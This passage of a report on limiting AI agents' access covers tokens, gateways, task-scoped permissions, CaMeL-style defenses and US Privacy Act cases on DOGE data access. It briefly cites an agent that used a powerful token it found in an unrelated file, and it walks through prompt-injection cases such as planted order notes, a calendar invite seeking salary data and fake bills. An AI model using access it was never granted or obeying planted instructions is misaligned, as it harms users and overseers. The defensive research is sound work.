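The rules also let an agent start with read access and request more later. The agent looks up the customer's record with a read token. When it tries to save the new address, the server can refuse and name the missing permission. The client then requests a new token, the authorization server decides whether to grant it, and the user may have to agree again. An agent that only needs to answer a question about a delivery never gets write access.

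But the new token should also include the old permissions, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent can therefore accumulate permissions during a long session. If it reads a planted order note just after a legitimate address change, it may still have a write token. The shop can reduce this risk by making write tokens expire within minutes.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) observes that the July revision mostly clarifies how established OAuth practice applies to agents and introduces no fundamentally new authorization concepts. One clarification concerns refresh tokens, which let a client obtain new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. They suit long tasks, but the client has to store them safely because a thief could use them in the same way.

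Authorization in MCP remains optional, and the July rules apply only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from its local environment instead. The rules cover only the connection to the MCP server, so the server may still log in to the customer database with a service account that can change every record, unless the shop adds token exchange or another control for that step.

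The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project now offers an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Administrators use their company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, to set which MCP servers each group of employees may reach. Employees sign in once and see no consent screens for individual servers. Okta is the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic has built it into Claude.

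If the shop's human support staff use Claude to change addresses, the shop could use this extension to block the warehouse team's agents from the customer server. Employees also can't connect a personal account by mistake. But an administrator's error now applies to a whole group at once, and no employee sees a consent screen that might reveal it. InfoQ (2026) reports the writer Ehsan Hosseini's point that the extension controls which servers a client can connect to, but companies still need separate rules for individual sensitive actions.

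### Rules based on roles and attributes

Once the database has identified an agent, someone has to decide what that agent may do. The simplest method is role-based access control. The shop defines a "support" role that may read contact details and change addresses, and assigns it to the agent. A manager can review a short list of roles without understanding the software. But the role grants the same access whether or not a customer has asked for anything. Surapani and colleagues consider roles too coarse for deciding individual calls, because a support assistant's permissions should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

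Attribute-based access control takes such facts into account. The shop could allow an address change only if the record belongs to the customer on an open support ticket, the customer has signed in within the past 15 minutes, and nobody has changed the address in the past 30 days. Once a manager has approved the rule, a program called a policy engine collects the facts from the ticket system, the sign-in service and the database, and allows or refuses each call.

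The decision is only as reliable as those facts. If the model itself fills in a field called "customer confirmed", the agent is supplying the evidence for its own request, and a planted note can make it enter "yes". The shop should take the confirmation from a button that the customer pressed. An engine that refuses requests when facts are missing will also turn away an honest customer if the sign-in service responds too slowly.

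A related method bases access on relationships between people and records. A caseworker's agent at a benefits agency could open only the files assigned to that caseworker, which would keep a hijacked agent out of most claimants' files. The agency could also allow an action only if both the agent's role and the caseworker's permissions permit it, so that a caseworker couldn't use a powerful agent to reach a restricted file. Neither rule prevents harm to claimants whose files are assigned to the caseworker.

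### A gateway that checks each call

A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and the shop's services and inspects every tool call before it goes through. In the address case, it checks that the token is valid and covers address changes, and that the customer number in the call matches the one in the token. It also checks that the call changes only the address in one record, and that the shop can deliver to the new address. If any check fails, the gateway blocks the call before it reaches the database. The gateway records its decision and the rule it applied in a log that the agent can't edit.

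The people who write the rules decide in advance which calls to allow, and the model's reasons for a call don't affect that decision. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical attack on a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The model tries to look up the salary. Even if the checkpoint doesn't recognize the invitation as an attack, it blocks the lookup because the task covered only reading the calendar, and it blocks the outgoing email because nobody had granted permission to send one.

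The address agent is harder to protect because its task does include a write, and the protection depends on where the checkpoint is. A checkpoint inside the agent's software has access to the conversation, so it may detect that the new address came from an order note and not from the customer. But a script or a second agent can bypass it by calling the database directly. A checkpoint at the database catches every call, but it receives only a valid token and a plausible address. Surapani and colleagues describe six possible positions, each of which misses something different, and recommend combining several.

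Surapani and colleagues rate the delay from these checks as low to moderate at each position but give no measurements. If the checks took 50 milliseconds per call, a task with 40 calls would take two seconds longer, which a customer would hardly notice beside the time the model needs to write its replies. A check that depends on another organization's system could take much longer. The shop must also decide what happens when the gateway breaks down. It could let some lookups continue, but letting writes through unchecked would defeat the gateway's purpose.

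Old federal systems are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a benefits system has a single login that can change every field in every record, and the system can't read a token that names one claimant. The agency can put a gateway in front of it that checks the narrow token, then uses the old login to make the permitted change. Kasselman and colleagues also allow for such systems by letting an agent exchange its main credential for one that the older system accepts.

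This arrangement can work, but it only moves the broad permission to the gateway. A flaw in the gateway could expose every record, and anyone who finds the old login elsewhere, much as the PocketOS agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, can bypass the checks. The old system's log will show only the gateway, so the agency has to match it with the gateway's own log to find out which agent changed an address and for whom.

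A gateway that checks calls one at a time can also miss a harmful series of them. An agent that looks up 5,000 customers individually makes 5,000 permitted calls. A daily limit would stop that, but it's harder to prevent an agent from combining a few harmless lookups into something sensitive. None of the ten families of controls that Surapani and colleagues examined fully limits how much information an agent may combine for one task.

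### Approval, dry runs and reversible changes

The planted note about the customer's own address can pass every check at the database. The shop can still withhold the write, show it to someone first, or make it easy to undo.

Read-only access is the simplest default. Most questions about a delivery need only a lookup, so the agent gets write access only when a customer wants to change something. In other conversations, instructions planted in an order note can't make the agent change anything, although they may still make it disclose what it reads.

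For the remaining requests, the shop can use a dry run, in which the address tool returns a preview of the change without saving it. The preview shows the number of records affected and the old and new addresses. If it lists 4,000 records instead of one, the gateway can reject the request automatically. Otherwise, a person reviews it. After approval, the gateway should carry out exactly the change in the preview, because if the model writes the call again, the new version may differ from the one the person approved.

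The choice of approver matters as much as the preview. A support clerk can see whether an address looks real but doesn't know where the customer lives. The customer knows, but a thief who has taken over the customer's session will approve the thief's address. The shop could instead send a confirmation request to the phone number or email address already on file. That fails if the thief also controls those or the customer has lost access to them, so some cases will still need a clerk who can check the customer's identity another way.

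Surapani and colleagues criticize approval screens that show only "Allow this action?" They want the screen to show the operation, the system, the exact inputs, the kind of data and the sources that influenced the request. The approver should be able to approve once, narrow the permission, edit the inputs or refuse. In the address case, the list of sources might reveal the attack by showing the clerk that the new address came from an old order note.

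The main objection to human approval is fatigue. Surapani and colleagues argue that people who see the same approval screen all day begin to click without reading, or choose a setting that approves all future requests, but they don't measure the effect. Anthropic's usage logs are somewhat consistent with this argument, since experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without manual approval more often than new users did. Those users may also have learned when the agent was reliable, so the logs don't prove fatigue.

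Approval also takes time. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each of 400 address changes a day spends more than three hours on them. Surapani and colleagues therefore suggest matching the control to the risk. Low-risk reads go ahead with a narrow token and a log entry, medium-risk operations go through server checks, and a person approves payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions. An address change could fall into either of the last two groups. The shop might let most of them through and send a clerk only those for expensive parcels that are about to ship.

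It is therefore important that the shop can reverse a bad change. It can keep the old address in the record's history, notify the customer through the old contact details, and wait a day before using the new address for valuable orders. The agent's own credential must not allow it to delete the history or shorten the wait. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions is a similar safeguard.

A delay annoys honest customers who need a parcel quickly, and an undo function can restore only what is in the database. Restoring the correct address won't bring back a parcel the thief already has. At a benefits agency, a claimant may miss a deadline to appeal because the notice went to the wrong house. Disclosures can't be undone at all, so the limits on what an agent reads have to work the first time.

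### NIST's proposed demonstration project

The US standards agency NIST wants to show organizations how to combine several of these measures. The draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The center would build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The project would try to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, control and log its actions, and track where its prompts and data came from.

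The candidate technologies include MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and Next Generation Access Control. SPIFFE, which Kasselman and colleagues also use, is a system for issuing credentials to software. Next Generation Access Control is an attribute-based standard for detailed access rules. NIST is mostly testing whether existing standards are adequate, which is sensible because agencies already run login systems based on some of them.

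Booth and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also leave open how to tell whether a user may see an answer that the agent has assembled from several sources. Surapani and colleagues found this problem of combined information unsolved.

The public comment period ran from February 5 to April 2, 2026, and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November 10 conference talk. The announcement still described the demonstration project as "planned". The concept paper is a technical proposal, not official guidance, and doesn't require agencies to do anything.

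The project would begin with agents that an organization runs for its own work, such as office assistants, security tools and software development agents. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources to a possible later phase. Much of the resulting guide would probably apply to the shop's support agent. It would not cover a customer's personal AI assistant that signs in to change the address, or an assistant that a claimant sends to a benefits website.

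## Tests of task-level permissions and data-flow controls

Task-level permissions are meant to remove the excess access that comes with a fixed role. Software outside the agent reads the assigned task, determines the smallest set of permissions needed to complete it, and issues credentials for only those permissions. Researchers have tested this approach and others that check each call or track where data came from, but nearly all of the tests use invented tasks.

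### Permissions worked out from the task

Noyan's design grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a role ceiling, a fixed list of every permission a department's agents may ever hold. The second is a classifier, a model that predicts which permissions a task needs based on its wording. The third is a short list of prohibited combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, meant to break up Willison's lethal trifecta. If an engineer asks an agent to summarize a page in the company wiki, the agent can read the wiki and do nothing else, although the role ceiling allows twelve other tools. The agent takes no part in the decision, so it can't invent reasons for more access.

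To test the design, Noyan built a set of 600 tasks with known answers for TechCorp, a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests from the company's policy, without seeing the list of 15 permissions. In a separate step, a model then labeled each request with the minimum permissions it required. Separating the steps kept the model from writing requests that revealed their labels.

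A single reviewer then relabeled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's choices, and the two sets of labels differed on 20. After a second look, the reviewer attributed 10 of the differences to mistakes in the human labels and 8 to mistakes in the model's, and found 2 ambiguous. So even a careful person doesn't always know which permissions a task needs. The check is weaker because the same person made the human labels and settled the disagreements.

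The first version of the dataset also contained 46 plausible requests that needed something the department's ceiling forbade. Noyan widened some ceilings and clarified the policy, which reduced the number to 3. A real agency's written access rules could have similar gaps, and staff would discover them when the agent refused ordinary work.

### Excess and missing permissions

Noyan (2026) reports the results in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Two of the three classifiers learned from 500 of the tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only six examples. Noyan tested all three on the remaining 100:

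| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-frequency model | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained for this job | 23% | 21% |

RoBERTa-large is tiny by current standards and took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics chip. Noyan argues that it doesn't need to grow as agents become more capable, because it reads the user's request rather than judging the agent's behavior. It also runs on the organization's own machines, so the organization doesn't have to send task descriptions to an outside company.

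Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and at least 90% of grants had to be necessary, averaged over the permission types. No setting met both conditions. At RoBERTa's strictest setting, 94% of grants were necessary, but 27% of tasks lacked a needed permission. At Haiku's loosest setting, 10% of tasks still lacked one, and only about 70% of grants were necessary.

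The full system removes 84.4% of the "attack surface", compared with 27.9% for the role ceiling alone. Noyan gives each permission 1 to 3 points according to its risk, for a total of 31 points across all 15 permissions, and the percentages are the share of those points that each method removes. Few companies would give every agent every permission, so the role ceiling is a fairer baseline. The classifier still removes 78.3% of the points that the ceiling leaves.

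But the score rises whenever a permission is removed, even one the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The full system left 23% of the test tasks without something they needed. With only 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%.

The rules against combining certain permissions did not reduce risk further while the classifier was working. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in three departments and none in the other three. They also blocked legitimate work, from 6% of tasks in Engineering to 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one of the two conflicting permissions, but the role ceiling contained both. Noyan therefore recommends enforcing the rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, but hasn't tested this.

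### One ambiguous request

Suppose an employee in TechCorp's customer success department writes, "Find out why the Harris account was billed twice and let them know." The employee means the finance team, which uses the chat service Slack, but the classifier treats "them" as the customer. It assigns 85% confidence that the task requires outside email and 30% that the task requires posting on Slack.

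Noyan's recommended cutoffs are 80% for the riskiest permissions (including outside email), 60% for the middle group and 40% for the safest. With these cutoffs, the system grants outside email, which the task doesn't need, and withholds Slack, which the task does need.

The employee will notice the missing permission first, because the agent finds the double charge, can't report it, and either stops or asks for more access. The unneeded permission may go unnoticed until it causes harm. The agent might tell the customer about an internal billing dispute, or follow an instruction planted in an old message and email account details to a stranger. The other two layers wouldn't catch this error, because TechCorp's policy lets the department email customers, so Noyan exempted it from the rule against combining database access with outside email.

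A 90% cutoff for email would prevent the wrong grant here. It would also withhold email from some employees who do mean the customer, and the agent still couldn't post on Slack. Asking the employee a short question would fix both errors, but the system has to recognize that it should ask, and 85% confidence doesn't signal much uncertainty.

Other requests are clear but don't show all the access the agent will need. In Noyan's example, an agent investigating a software fault seems to need only the ticket system, but the ticket leads it to a code repository, and it then has to run the code to reproduce the fault. A classifier that decides permissions based only on the first request must either grant too little access for the task or grant more than the request seems to justify.

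### Can anyone misuse a credential that was never issued?

Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however clever or deceptive the agent is. This is true of any single credential, and it gives withholding credentials an advantage over filters and written rules, which an attacker can sometimes defeat with the right wording. But the protection holds only if the agent can't reach another copy. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token that nobody had issued to it.

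The claim also shifts the risk to the component that issues credentials. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description. In the worst case, the agent receives every permission its role ceiling allows except the prohibited combinations, roughly the access many agents have today. An attacker could also wait for a task from an employee with a higher ceiling.

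An organization can reduce this risk by giving the classifier only what its own employee typed. That is harder at a benefits agency, where a claimant's letter often starts the task. If software turns the letter into a task description, the claimant has helped write the request for permissions. All 600 of Noyan's tasks are legitimate, so the results don't show how often someone could exploit this.

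Credentials that the system issues can still be misused, and some are very broad. TechCorp has a single permission for reading databases, which covers both harmless and sensitive tables. This permission accounted for 34% of the excess risk that remained with RoBERTa. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier.

### Leases and a budget for extra access

An agent could instead ask for permissions as it discovers that it needs them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a way to limit such requests. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily get more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each extra permission expires. In the paper's example, extra read access lasts at most 60 minutes and extra write access at most 20. Holding extra permissions also uses up a budget that slowly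 refills.

The cost per minute is s × Σ(h × w), where the sum covers every borrowed permission:

- **w** is the power of the permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- **h** starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests.
- **s** reflects Meta's Rule of Two. It is 1.5 if the session has one of the three risky properties and 3 if it has two. The system refuses the third at any price.

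A session keeps its properties after a permission expires, because whatever the agent read is still in the model's input. An agent therefore can't read private data, give up the permission and then publish what it learned.

The model that plans the agent's steps can use the prices to choose a cheaper route. In one simulated task, the agent repairs a public code project. It borrows read access for 6 minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then read and write access for another 6 minutes at 14 units a minute, for a total of 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units.

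In a second simulation, the agent receives a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It gets read access to eight private projects before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and it keeps that access for 11 to 18 minutes. The fixed rule, not the budget, blocks publication. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, so limiting the minutes of access doesn't limit the harm.

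Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the design, and the simulations aren't evidence of how real agents behave. The main open question is whether models would respond to the prices. The paper cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time, so agents' choice of tools could improve. It also cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That is consistent with concerns about approval fatigue, although many of the requests may have deserved approval.

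The session rule would be awkward at a benefits agency, where handling a claim can involve all three properties. The agency would need an exception, or a trusted step that cleans the data, for some of its routine work.

### Five questions about each call

In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) check individual tool calls and, unlike Parkinson and colleagues, test their system against attacks. Before each call, a language model answers five multiple-choice questions: whether the user wants an action, whether the goal is clear, whether it is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the inputs match the request. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision, so the model never directly decides whether to allow the call.

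Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but her transaction history contains a note with instructions to pay Eve. The transfer tool suits the goal, but the recipient doesn't match the request, so the rules block the payment. The agent receives the reason and can try again with Bob's account. The answers to the first two questions depend only on what Alice wrote, so the note can't affect them.

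Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attacks on each of two open-weight models. They used AgentDojo's simulated workplaces and AgentDyn, a newer set of open-ended tasks in which outside instructions are sometimes useful. With Qwen3-235B, their figures work out as follows:

| Defense | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
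| None | 64.7% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| CaMeL | 67.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| MetaPermit | 71.2% | 14.5% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, attacks often diverted the unprotected agent from its task, so the protected agent completed more work. On AgentDyn, MetaPermit blocked every attack, but the protected agent completed only about a quarter as much work as the unprotected one. AgentDyn is probably closer to agency work, because a caseworker's agent has to act on requests in other people's letters.

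The security result is strong, but Ma and colleagues used five standard attack templates, and CAISI's tests showed that attacks written for a particular model can succeed far more often. In a harder test, Ma and colleagues gave the answering model 95 malicious calls along with planted text that revealed the rules. The text changed some answers, most often the answer about risk, but none of the calls got through. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of ordinary attacks succeeded.

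MetaPermit's decisions are also less consistent than the headline claim of "31% more consistent" suggests. When Ma and colleagues repeated 50 requests 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% when a language model decided directly. The other 58% could succeed on one try and fail on another, which would be hard to explain to a claimant.

### CaMeL and the fixed plan

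MetaPermit still relies on a language model to assess calls that an attacker may have influenced. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to avoid this, building on Willison's earlier idea. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which tools may run and under what conditions. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and can only return values such as a date or an amount. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the calls.

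Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to read a claimant's letter and update the phone number on the claim. The plan is to open the letter, extract a phone number and write it to the claim the caseworker named. If the letter also contains an instruction to open someone else's record, the agent won't follow it, because the plan has no such step and the planning model never receives the letter. But if the phone number in the letter is false, the agent can still write it to the claim.

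Labels deal with part of that problem. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on CaMeL, explains that each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. The software checks these labels before each call. The agency could let a phone number from a letter into the contact field but refuse a bank account number until someone confirms it. It could also stop the agent from sending anything in a claimant's record to anyone else.

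In its original test on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with almost no successful attacks, and used 2.8 times as many tokens, according to Ma and colleagues. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a much higher cost in completed work when they reran it on the banking tasks for *The LLMbda Calculus*. They tried 16 tasks three times each, and compared CaMeL with RANDORI, an agent of their own. These are the results with GPT-5.2, leaving out attack runs that didn't finish:

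| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, fixed plan only | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, with label checks | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| RANDORI, with label checks | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

With the fixed plan alone, only one attack succeeded. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never include. Adding the label checks stopped the remaining attack, but also prevented the agent from completing 14 of the 32 tasks it had completed without them. Banking is a demanding case because paying a bill can require the agent to act on details from a document.

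RANDORI recovers much of that work by letting the planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, the plan can allow the payment to use the account number in that file. In a test with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 when Garby and colleagues switched off these approvals. Both successful attacks exploited such an approval by replacing the bill with a fake one, which the agent paid. Labels can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one in the same file, so the bank would need another check, such as a list of known payees.

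RANDORI also has a machine-checked proof that labels follow the data through every program. Garby and colleagues, who wrote RANDORI in a small programming language of their own, found gaps in CaMeL's labeling. For example, CaMeL relabels a value when the program changes it, but the fact that a value stayed the same can also reveal a secret. RANDORI's proof doesn't rule out wrong labels from a developer or approvals that the planning model shouldn't have given.

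### When agents pass work to each other

If a benefits agency splits work between an agent that reads letters and an agent that handles claims, installing CaMeL on both is not enough. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with an instruction planted in a database of job applicants. The agent that reads the database correctly treats the instruction as data. A coordinating agent then includes a summary of that data in its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model interprets the planted text as an order, and the agent emails the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent has followed its own plan.

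The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Its fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the software rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successes without protection were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. These standard attacks are therefore too weak to show how much protection CaMeL adds when a determined attacker targets a strong model.

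The effect on task completion is clearer. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models seem to write plans that handle more situations, so the losses may keep shrinking. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any rules on where data may go, and Garby and colleagues' results suggest that such rules would block more work.

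Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. Sometimes it could tell that another step was needed only after seeing a tool's output. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned similar data instead, and the coordinating agent continued with the wrong data. At a benefits agency, the same error could mean assessing a claim using last year's income.

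Agents that work by clicking on a screen, as some would have to with old federal software, are even harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a click's meaning depends on what is on the screen, which makes it difficult to write a rule about where its data may go. Tracking data in this way also slows agents substantially, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field that calls for sound rules on when software may relax a label.

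### From invented tasks to live records

None of these tests used live government or company records. TechCorp's policy doesn't let agents write to databases, so Noyan's results don't show how well a classifier would handle permission to change a benefit record. The classifier also learned from the same six departments it was tested on, so it could make more errors with a new department or an agency with different habits and jargon.

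Real requests depend on context that a single sentence leaves out. An employee might write "do the same for the other two" and expect the agent to remember yesterday's conversation. A classifier needs that history to work out the permissions, but the history may contain text from outsiders.

The simulated tools are also tidier than real ones. CaMeL's planning model needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to the tool descriptions. They consider this a modest, one-time job, but it could be much larger for an agency whose systems have decades of undocumented exceptions.

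The benchmarks count every blocked task as one failure, regardless of the consequences. A caseworker might fix a missing wiki permission in a minute, while a claimant whose payment stalls may miss the rent. If the 23% rate of missing permissions held at an agency with 10,000 tasks a day, staff would have to deal with about 2,300 such cases daily. They might start approving every request for more access, which would undo much of the benefit of limiting it.

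Before relying on such a system, an agency could measure how often it would block legitimate calls during the agency's real tasks. Noyan's design has an observe-only mode, in which agents keep their usual permissions while the system records each call it would have blocked. Staff could then check which of those calls were legitimate. The trial wouldn't make the agents safer while it ran, and it would reveal little about attacks unless the agency also planted harmless test instructions.

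## Federal access rules and how they have held

An agency that tries out an AI agent on real records must follow rules Congress wrote long before such software existed. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits who may see records about people, and a separate law requires agencies to secure their systems. Both laws faced a hard test in 2025, when staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit associated with Elon Musk, got access to personal data at several agencies. Court papers call these human staff members "DOGE agents".

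### The Privacy Act

The Act protects records that an agency retrieves by a person's name, number or other identifier. An agency may not disclose such a record to another person or agency without the individual's written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. The digital rights group EFF describes the law as a response to the surveillance powers of an "out-of-control President", meaning Richard Nixon.

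Two of the exceptions cover most everyday work. Employees may see a record in their own agency's files if they need it for their duties. An agency may also share a record for a "routine use" if that use is compatible with the reason it collected the information and the agency has announced it in the Federal Register.

An AI agent isn't an employee, so the first exception doesn't mention it. The most natural reading is that the agent is a tool of the person who uses it, so a caseworker who may open a veteran's file may have an agent open it. The agent may then open only the files the caseworker needs, and a token that covers only the caseworker's assigned files fits that limit much better than a service account for the whole database. An agent that works through files overnight is harder to fit under the exception, because the agency would have to name an employee whose duties required each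 lookup. If a vendor's model runs outside the agency, sending it a record may itself be a disclosure, and the agency would probably need a routine use that covers contractors.

The Act also requires agencies to protect records with appropriate safeguards and keep them accurate enough to make fair decisions about people. Agencies must record the date, purpose and recipient of most disclosures, but this account leaves out access by their own staff. A veteran who asked for it would learn that the VA had sent their file to another agency, but probably not that the VA's own AI agent had opened it 40 times.

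In 1988, Congress added rules for computerized matching of records to check who qualifies for federal benefits or to recover debts. The agencies must sign a written agreement that states the purpose, the records and the procedures, and a data integrity board at each agency must approve it. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, with a possible one-year extension. If a match suggests that someone isn't entitled to a payment, the agency must normally verify this independently and let the person contest it before stopping the payment.

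These rules address the mistaken match described earlier, in which one person loses a benefit because of another's income. They would clearly apply to an agent that compared two agencies' files for everyone on a benefit, but less clearly to one that looked up one claimant at a time, because Congress wrote the 1988 amendment with bulk comparisons in mind. An agent could make 50,000 single lookups in a week and produce much the same result as a bulk match, so an agency would be wise to get an agreement first. President Trump's March 2025 order against "information silos" pushes agencies to share more data, but an executive order can't repeal the Act.

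### Federal security law

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm a breach would cause. This duty extends to systems that contractors run for the agency. Before a system goes live, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. An inspector general or outside auditor evaluates the agency's security program every year.

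Agencies choose their security controls from NIST's catalog. Its least-privilege control limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access they need for assigned tasks. An agent is such a process, so the catalog fits agents better than the Privacy Act does, even though the catalog was written with ordinary programs in mind. Connecting an agent to a benefits database changes the system that the official approved, so the official should review the risk again before the agent gets a login.

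The weak point of these rules is enforcement. FISMA does not let citizens sue an agency over poor security, and an official who signs an authorization may accept a risk that an outsider would consider excessive. People who objected to DOGE's access therefore relied mainly on the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agencies' decisions.

### The ruling against OPM

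The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, holds sensitive records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. It began giving DOGE staff access to them in January 2025, and unions sued in February. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote of the federal court in New York ruled that OPM had violated the Privacy Act's limit on disclosure and its duty to protect records. Trujillo works for EFF, which represents the plaintiffs.

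Cote decided the case by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial if the parties don't really dispute the important facts. Her ruling is therefore firmer than the preliminary orders of 2025, which only predicted who would win. OPM had given 20 people administrator-level permissions without showing a legitimate need, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). They hadn't completed the required privacy training, and OPM hadn't followed least privilege. Cote had also called some of them "notably young and inexperienced" in her preliminary ruling of June 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026).

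The government mainly justified the access by saying that DOGE needed it to modernize OPM's technology, but Cote found no evidence that a modernization plan had prompted it. The government also argued that the case no longer mattered because only five of the DOGE staff still worked at OPM, none of them could open the data, and the agency had adopted permanent new safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. Cote answered that the government could drop those safeguards once the case ended, and that the real issue was whether OPM had broken the law "in spite of its procedures". In October she wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend" the access, according to Rogelberg's *Judge* (2026).

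Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The government argues that none is needed, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). The plaintiffs want the court to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE staff still hold, as Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports.

The court's reasoning would also apply to software in at least one situation. A developer may give an agent an administrator login because that is the quickest way to get a prototype working. An agency that allowed this with live records could explain the need for access no better than OPM did, and a written least-privilege policy wouldn't help if nobody had applied it to the agent. But this is one trial court's decision about access by people, and other courts don't have to follow it.

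### Treasury, Social Security and the other cases

The Treasury gave DOGE staff access to systems that pay out trillions of dollars. One staff member briefly had permission to edit a payment database. In sworn court statements in February 2025, Treasury officials said they had meant to give him read-only access and had found no sign that he changed anything. Judge Jeannette Vargas blocked DOGE staff's access that month because the Treasury had probably acted too hastily to meet the legal requirement for reasoned decisions. She later restored access for trained staff.

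In August 2025, a federal appeals court sided with the government in a separate case covering Treasury, OPM and the Education Department. Two of the three judges found it quite plausible that modernizing an agency's systems would require administrator-level access. They were reviewing a preliminary order, while Cote had much more evidence when she rejected the same explanation for OPM fourteen months later. The judges disagreed less about the law than about how much to trust an agency's stated reason before anyone has examined it.

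In March 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander ordered DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration to stop using personal data. The Supreme Court let them resume in June while the case continued, without deciding whether the access was lawful. In January 2026, the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to Hollander's court, disclosing that DOGE staff had shared agency data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved. The agency couldn't determine exactly what they had put there. By mid-2026, the government had failed to persuade Hollander to withdraw an order that opened the files on whether DOGE had defied her, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

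A fourth case concerns the Department of Labor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. HHS gave one DOGE affiliate administrator access to its grant payment system on the second day of his assignment. In 2026, Judge John Bates denied both sides' requests for summary judgment, as Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports. He found real disputes about whether the agencies had changed their access policies for DOGE and whether the affiliates were the agencies' employees. The second dispute matters because the Privacy Act's main exception covers only an agency's own staff.

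| Agency | Established | Disputed or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| OPM | Two violations of the Privacy Act | The remedy, including what happens to any copies |
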